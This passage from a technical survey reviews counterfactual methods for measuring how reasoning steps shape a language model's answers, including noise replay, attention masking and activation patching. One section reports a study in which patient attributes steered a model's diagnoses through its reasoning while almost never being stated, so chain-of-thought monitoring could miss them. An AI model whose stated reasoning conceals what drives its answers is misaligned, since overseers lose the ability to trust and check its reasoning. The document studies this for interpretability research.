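Reusing the same random draws works best while the edited text still resembles the original. If the edit adds one token, every later draw applies to a different token, so the draw that helped select "Wait" might now apply to the middle of a calculation. Even without this shift, the same draws apply to different probabilities once the model has taken another approach.

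Total variation distance measures how much two distributions differ:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i |p_i - q_i|.$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no tokens in common. In the example with "So", "Wait" and "Now", it is 0.20.

The two draws can produce the same token with probability at most $1 - \mathrm{TV}$, which is 80% here, no matter how a researcher links them. Maximal coupling reaches this limit. It keeps the original token if the edit did not lower that token's probability. If the edit lowered it from $p$ to $q$, the method keeps the token with probability $q/p$ and otherwise chooses among the tokens whose probability rose, in proportion to each one's increase.

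Sharing one uniform draw usually does worse. The two runs agree only if the draw falls where a token's original segment overlaps its new one. With the order "So", "Wait", "Now", they agree 75% of the time. Changing one token's probability moves the segments of every token after it in the order, so agreement can drop much more with a large vocabulary.

Mahale measured the loss on artificial distributions. At a distance of about 0.18, maximal coupling agreed 82% of the time for vocabularies of 32 to 100,000 tokens. A shared uniform draw agreed at most 63% of the time, and only 0.4% at the largest vocabulary. Sorting the vocabulary by probability before each draw helped in some tests and hurt in others. Mahale recommends maximal coupling, although it requires the original distribution at every draw, which takes an extra pass through the model.

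Gumbel noise is a reasonable compromise because it needs neither a fixed order nor both distributions at once. For any vocabulary size, two runs with the same Gumbel noise agree with a probability of at least

$$\frac{1 - \mathrm{TV}}{1 + \mathrm{TV}},$$

which is about 69% at a distance of 0.18.

A long replay can still diverge from the original trace even when each token is very likely to match. If an irrelevant edit changes each later distribution by a distance of 0.001, the chance that the next 1,000 tokens all match is about 37% even with maximal coupling, and for 4,000 tokens it is about 2%. After the texts diverge, the old noise may be no more informative than new noise, which would make the replay equivalent to a fresh continuation.

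Maximal coupling is also an assumption about what would have happened, so using it instead of Gumbel noise can change the answer for a single run.

Mahale's results all come from artificial chains and distributions, and the exact percentages for shared uniform draws depend on how the distributions were constructed. Chatzi et al. and Ravfogel et al. used real language models, but with short texts and models of at most 8 billion parameters. Their experiments show that replay is possible, but neither group used it to measure the influence of steps in a long reasoning trace.

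### When an unchanged run doesn't repeat itself

Replay also assumes that the model computes the same probabilities each time it receives the same text, which isn't always true. Mahale cites a 2025 test by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that generated 1,000 completions of one prompt at temperature zero. At that setting the model always takes the most likely token, so there are no random draws to replay. The test still produced 80 different completions, which first diverged at the 103rd token.

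The cause was the way servers process requests in batches. The result of a calculation can vary slightly with batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. This difference is enough to change the text when two tokens are almost tied. With software that gives the same result for every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

A researcher therefore needs to save more than the random draws. The replay also has to run on the same setup as the original, because a different graphics processor or software version can change the calculation. To check that the replay matches the original, the researcher can replay the run without an edit and measure how often the steps or the answer change. Mahale recommends not reporting any effect smaller than the variation in these unedited replays.

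### Replaying meanings instead of tokens

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, argue that replaying tokens can preserve the token chosen rather than its meaning. In their example, an agent in a text-based game meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. In a second scene, the agent meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. Reusing the noise from the first scene makes the agent more likely to pick option 2 again, although this would replace a cautious action with a reckless one.

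Their method therefore carries over the meaning of the action. The researcher chooses a set of meanings, such as cautious and courageous. Given a cautious action, the method infers what noise could have led to that meaning and uses this noise to predict the meaning of the action in the new scene. It then selects an action with that meaning, favoring actions the model is more likely to take there.

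Suppose the agent acts cautiously 70% of the time with the bear and 50% of the time with the lion, and the same uniform draw decides between caution and courage in both cases. If the agent is cautious with the bear, the draw was below 0.7. The agent is also cautious with the lion if the draw was below 0.5, so observing caution with the bear raises the probability of caution with the lion from 50% to 0.5/0.7, or 71%, however the options are numbered.

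Pona and colleagues tested the method on short biographies written by GPT2-XL, an older model, after altering its internal activations to make the text more typical of women's biographies. The most likely profession changed in 4% of cases with their method and in 40% with token replay. When they changed the last token of prompts taken from online comments, the most likely emotion in the continuation changed in 2% of cases with their method and in 32% with token replay. The gap was smaller when another language model chose the categories, with rates of 12% and 38% for the biographies.

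These comparisons favour the new method because it is designed to preserve the categories that the researchers measured. A lower rate of change isn't necessarily more accurate. If making a biography more typical of women would have changed the profession, a method that preserves the profession hides part of the effect.

The approach could still solve some practical problems with reasoning traces. A researcher could treat "10 x 4 plus 7 x 4" and "17 x 4" as the same decision to multiply, even though the wording and number of tokens differ. The approach also doesn't need access to the model's internal probabilities, although it needs many samples. But the researcher has to choose the categories, and different categories can give different counterfactuals for the same run.

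### Keeping steps whose inputs did not change

Li and colleagues, whose work on credit in reinforcement learning came up earlier, use a simpler rule. A later step keeps its original result if its input is exactly the same as in the original run, and otherwise gets a new random draw. This in effect assumes that a step's random draw with one input is independent of the draw it would have had with another.

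On the four-step chain, this rule would also give the filler steps a score of zero, because no later step uses them. For the retrieval in the original run, it would give −0.475 instead of −0.50, because the tool call is redrawn whenever the retrieval changes, and the new draw occasionally reverses the retrieval. In the run where the tool call had reversed the retrieval, the rule would give −0.225, while replaying the original draw gives zero. Both rules reproduce the chain's probabilities exactly, so we could not determine which score is right by observing more runs.

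Li and colleagues tested their method in small artificial environments with a limited number of states. There, a run that departs from its original path can return to an earlier state by chance, and the rule then reuses the original results from that point. This seldom happens with text, because the input to each token is the entire prefix. After an edit, every later prefix contains the edited words, so no later input matches the original and the rule resamples every later token.

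The rule is more useful for agents, because some of their steps receive only part of the earlier text. If an edited trace leads to the same database query, and the database is in the same state, the researcher can reuse the saved response. The researcher can also reuse the saved output of a second model that receives only a short instruction from the first, provided the instruction is identical. The agent's next sentence would still need a new draw, because the agent reads the edited text as well as the response.

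## Can interventions inside the model avoid the problem?

The methods so far all change the text, which leaves either words that no longer fit together or a new trace that is hard to compare with the original. A researcher with access to the model's internals can instead leave every word in place and change what information from a step reaches later tokens.

### How a step reaches later tokens

The network represents each token by a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and updates that state in a series of layers. For token $i$ in layer $l$, the update has two parts:

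$$b_i = h_i^{(l-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}\big(h_1^{(l-1)}, \dots, h_i^{(l-1)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(l)} = b_i + \mathrm{MLP}(b_i).$$

The MLP processes each token separately, so only attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Attention consists of several heads. For token $i$, each head computes a weighted sum $\sum_{j \le i} w_{ij} v_j$, where $v_j$ is information from the state of token $j$ and the weights $w_{ij}$ add up to 1.

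If the text stays fixed, a step can influence later predictions only when later tokens attend to it, directly or through the tokens in between. Attention masking sets the attention weights on the step to zero. Activation patching replaces the step's hidden states with states from another run.

### Blocking attention to one sentence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues masked one sentence at a time, in all layers and heads. At each later token, they calculated the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the mask. They then averaged the logarithms of these divergences over the tokens in each later sentence, which gives a score for each pair of masked and later sentences.

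In the base-16 problem, the model first proposed 20 bits and later found the correct answer, 19. The scores linked sentence 12, where the model decides to recheck the 20, to sentence 43, where it notes the discrepancy, and to sentence 66, where it explains that leading zeros don't count. Resampling had identified sentence 13 as the turning point, but it was less suited to tracing such direct connections.

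Bogdan and colleagues compared the masking scores with the sentence-to-sentence scores from resampling. The rank correlation was positive in 19 of 20 traces but averaged only 0.20. It rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, where direct effects should make up more of the total effect that resampling measures. They consider this substantial because the two methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. But even at 0.34, one ranking accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other, so the agreement is too weak to confirm any individual link.

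The researchers state that masking also depends on two assumptions, that the model's token predictions capture what a sentence means and that blocking attention doesn't push the model into behaviour it would never normally show. They concede that masking gives the model information unlike anything it normally processes.

Averaging logarithms also gives too little weight to a single decisive token. Suppose a sentence has ten tokens, and masking produces a divergence of 1 at one of them and 0.001 at the other nine. The ordinary average is 0.10, but averaging the logarithms is equivalent to a divergence of 0.002. A sentence with a divergence of 0.01 at every token would score five times higher, although no token in it depends much on the masked step. In mathematical traces, the dependence is often concentrated in one number.

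Masking can show where a result was first reused, even when later text restates it. If a researcher masks "17 x 4 = 68" in the arithmetic example, the 68 in "68 + 5 = 73" becomes harder to predict, unless the model recalculates it from the question. The 73 remains almost as easy to predict as before.

### Holding the hidden states as well as the words

Masking a sentence holds the later words constant, but the tokens between it and a later sentence can no longer attend to it, so their hidden states change. The later sentence attends to those changed states, so the score for a distant pair of sentences does not measure a purely direct effect.

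*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) studied how facts in a prompt affect the answer when both the words of the reasoning and its hidden states are held fixed. Qwen3-8B had to diagnose thyroid conditions from patient records. The researchers removed one attribute from a record, had the model reason without it, and found the earliest point where the model had settled on an answer. They then restored the attribute but kept the reasoning and its hidden states the same, so only the answer could change.

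The direct effect was about 7% of the total effect for the patient's sex and 14% for an attribute called "query on thyroxine". Most of the influence therefore seems to have entered while the model was reasoning, although the attributes almost never appeared in the traces as reasons. If the researchers had held only the words fixed, the attribute could also have acted through the hidden states of the reasoning tokens. The percentages are approximate because they compare the effect on a forced early answer with the effect on the final answer.

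### Copying hidden states from another run

In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two inputs, saves some hidden states from the first run, and substitutes them during the second:

$$h_{i,\,\text{second}}^{(l)} \leftarrow h_{j,\,\text{first}}^{(l)}.$$

Later layers and tokens then use the substituted state. The two runs may differ in length, so the researcher must decide which token $j$ corresponds to token $i$. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) simplifies this choice by placing the same response after two different prompts and matching tokens by their position in the response.

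The conclusions a patch supports depend on which states the researcher copies and where. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) copies a single state from a reasoning trace into a run that must answer immediately. If the model then answers correctly, the state contained enough information for the answer, but the original run may not have used it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which uses the same method, points out that even a state from a trace with a wrong answer can lead to the correct one.

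*Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) works in the opposite direction, replacing the states of the reasoning tokens with states from a run without reasoning and measuring how far the answer's log-probability falls. As a control, it patches the same number of random positions outside the reasoning. A larger fall than in the control suggests that the answer depends on the reasoning tokens, but doesn't show which of their contents it depends on. Both measures count any rise in log-probability as zero, so random variation makes the average fall look larger.

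### Patches with a predicted answer

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, designed patches that should each produce one particular new answer. Each problem is a chain of two to six lookups in a list of facts about invented names. Suppose A leads to B and B leads to C, and the model writes B as its first step and C as its answer. In a second prompt, A leads to D instead. Both prompts include the fact that D leads to E.

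They save the hidden states of the tokens where the model writes D in the second run and substitute them for the states of B in the first run, where the text still contains B. The model then writes the remaining steps itself, always choosing the most likely token. The patch succeeds only if the answer becomes E. Because the later steps can change in response to the patch, this tests the total effect.

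For Qwen3-4B, 76.9% of 851 patches at layer 8 produced the predicted answer, compared with 11.3% when the researchers patched the same states into a random position. Patching the fact in the prompt instead of the written step succeeded 83% of the time, which they treat as the upper limit. They report that patching a step reaches about 96% of this limit, but 76.9% divided by 83% is 93%.

They also replaced B with D in the text itself and let the model continue. This produced the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. On matched items, 111 answers changed only after the text edit and 14 only after the patch, a gap of 11.4 percentage points. The gap was 20.2 points for chains of two lookups and 6.6 for chains of six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the model relies on its written steps, and recommend treating its scores as upper bounds.

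The gap could also mean that patching understates the step's effect on the answer. Text editing exceeded the supposed limit of 83%, so a patch may not transfer the new content completely. After a patch at layer 8, later tokens can still attend to B in the earlier layers, whereas a text edit removes B from the step. The patch also cuts off part of a name if the two names have different numbers of tokens. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane suggest that a model may change its answer after a text edit because it rereads the altered trace, but rereading is also how a written step would normally affect the answer.

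The smaller Qwen3-1.7B gave the predicted answer after 54.8% of patches at its best middle layer. The smaller model's rate fell from 68.4% for two lookups to 29.7% for six, while the larger model's stayed between 75% and 79%. The smaller model produced a correct answer in the required format on 120 of 250 problems, compared with 224 for the larger one, so the two results come from different sets of problems.

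### Where the patch goes changes the result

Addition gave the opposite result. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, tested GPT-OSS-20B on 256 sums of two three-digit numbers. They wrote the traces from a template based on the model's usual style. For 111 + 435, the trace includes

"111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546."

The researchers changed the second 511 to 611 and checked whether the model wrote 641 or 541 as the next sum. It wrote 641 only 21.1% of the time, which suggests that it barely used the most recent number.

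They then left the text unchanged and patched in that number's hidden state from a run in which the sum really was 611. Patches between layers 5 and 19 mostly produced the altered sum, while earlier and later patches mostly produced the original one. Kang and colleagues suggest that the first few layers detect that an altered number doesn't fit its context, after which the model relies on it less. A patch in the middle layers would overwrite any sign of this mismatch with a state from a run without one. In the last layers, the patch probably comes too late to change the sum.

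In the addition experiment, patching could therefore reveal much more dependence than text editing, so text-editing scores aren't upper bounds in general. The two studies' results may also differ because one measured the final answer and the other measured the next sum. Another possible reason is that each result appeared once in the lookup traces, while the addition trace contained a second 511 that contradicted the edit.

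### Freezing the attention patterns

To test whether the model was attending to different tokens after the edit, Kang and colleagues froze its attention weights. The model still used the information $v_j$ from the edited text, but with weights $w_{ij}$ taken from runs on 20 separate addition problems, either without an edit or with a similar edit. The weights from the runs with a similar edit served as a control for the effect of freezing itself.

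The table shows how often the model wrote the altered sum.

| Change to the trace | Altered sum |
|---|---|
| First 511 changed | 9.4% |
| Second 511 changed | 21.1% |
| Second 511 changed, attention frozen from edited runs | 14.7% |
| Second 511 changed, attention frozen from unedited runs | 73.3% |
| Both changed | 100% |

With the weights from unedited runs, the model used the altered number most of the time. The low rate after an ordinary edit, 21.1%, therefore probably reflects a change in where the model gets its information. The model may rely heavily on the written sum when nothing contradicts it, although the 21.1% alone might suggest that the sum has little effect.

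The last row supports this explanation. When both copies contained the altered number, the model always used it. When the copies differed, it seems to have worked out the sum from earlier text, such as the original question. It could have done this without recognising that a researcher had interfered, just by resolving the contradiction as it would after making a mistake of its own.

Freezing attention can also damage the computation. At the step where the model first copies the completed sum, both sets of frozen weights produced fewer altered answers than leaving attention free. At the first addition, freezing the weights from edited runs made the model output seemingly random numbers. The 73.3% comes from the second addition, which the researchers chose for closer study, and most other steps showed a weaker pattern. The figure is evidence that the model can change how it reaches an answer,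 but not a precise estimate of how much it relies on written sums in ordinary runs.

Kang and colleagues also looked for an internal sign of the mismatch. When they subtracted a direction in the hidden states that earlier research had associated with backtracking, the rate of altered sums rose from 21.1% to 56.6%. However, they consider the result inconclusive because the edited states did not on average contain more of this direction than the unedited ones. Subtracting it may have made the model less likely to reject any number, whether or not the direction was why the model had originally ignored the edited one.

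### Removing concepts at the answer

Researchers can also remove part of a hidden state. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into features that researchers treat as concepts. They compared the hidden state at the answer position in two runs, one where the model answered directly and one where it reasoned first. They then took the features that were active in both runs, removed them from the direct-answer run, and measured how much less likely the answer became.

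Removing the shared features had a much larger effect than removing the same number of random ones, but the amount of overlap between the two states poorly predicted the size of the effect. High overlap raised the chance of an above-median effect by only 8%. The effect also varied considerably between layers. A concept can therefore appear in both the reasoning and the answer without having produced the answer.

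This method can't identify an influential step, because it changes only the answer position, where information from the whole trace has already come together.

### States the model would not produce

An intervention inside the model can leave the text intact and still push the computation off-policy. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that common interventions, including some based on sparse autoencoders, often move hidden states outside the range the model normally produces.

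For example, suppose a state consists of two numbers and all natural states lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. Combining the first number of one natural state, (1, 0), with the second number of another, (0, 1), gives (1, 1), which is outside that range at a distance of about 1.41. Copying a complete state avoids this problem, but puts the state among others from a different run. After the addition patch, for example, a state representing 611 follows a calculation that gave 511.

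Some unnatural changes are harmless. For example, if the next computation multiplies the state $h$ by a matrix $W$, adding a change $v$ has no effect when $Wv = 0$. Other unnatural changes may activate a pathway that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues show with artificial examples that such a pathway can produce the output the researcher expected. If the patched model gives the predicted answer, that is therefore strong evidence that the patch carried the intended content, but weaker evidence that the original run used the same pathway.

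A researcher could check for damage by patching in states from a different problem that also reaches 511. The content would be the same, so any change in the answer would come from the patch itself. This check can't detect a change of route caused by a contradiction, because the patch wouldn't introduce one. To detect that, the researcher would need to change every copy of the number and compare the result with changing only one.
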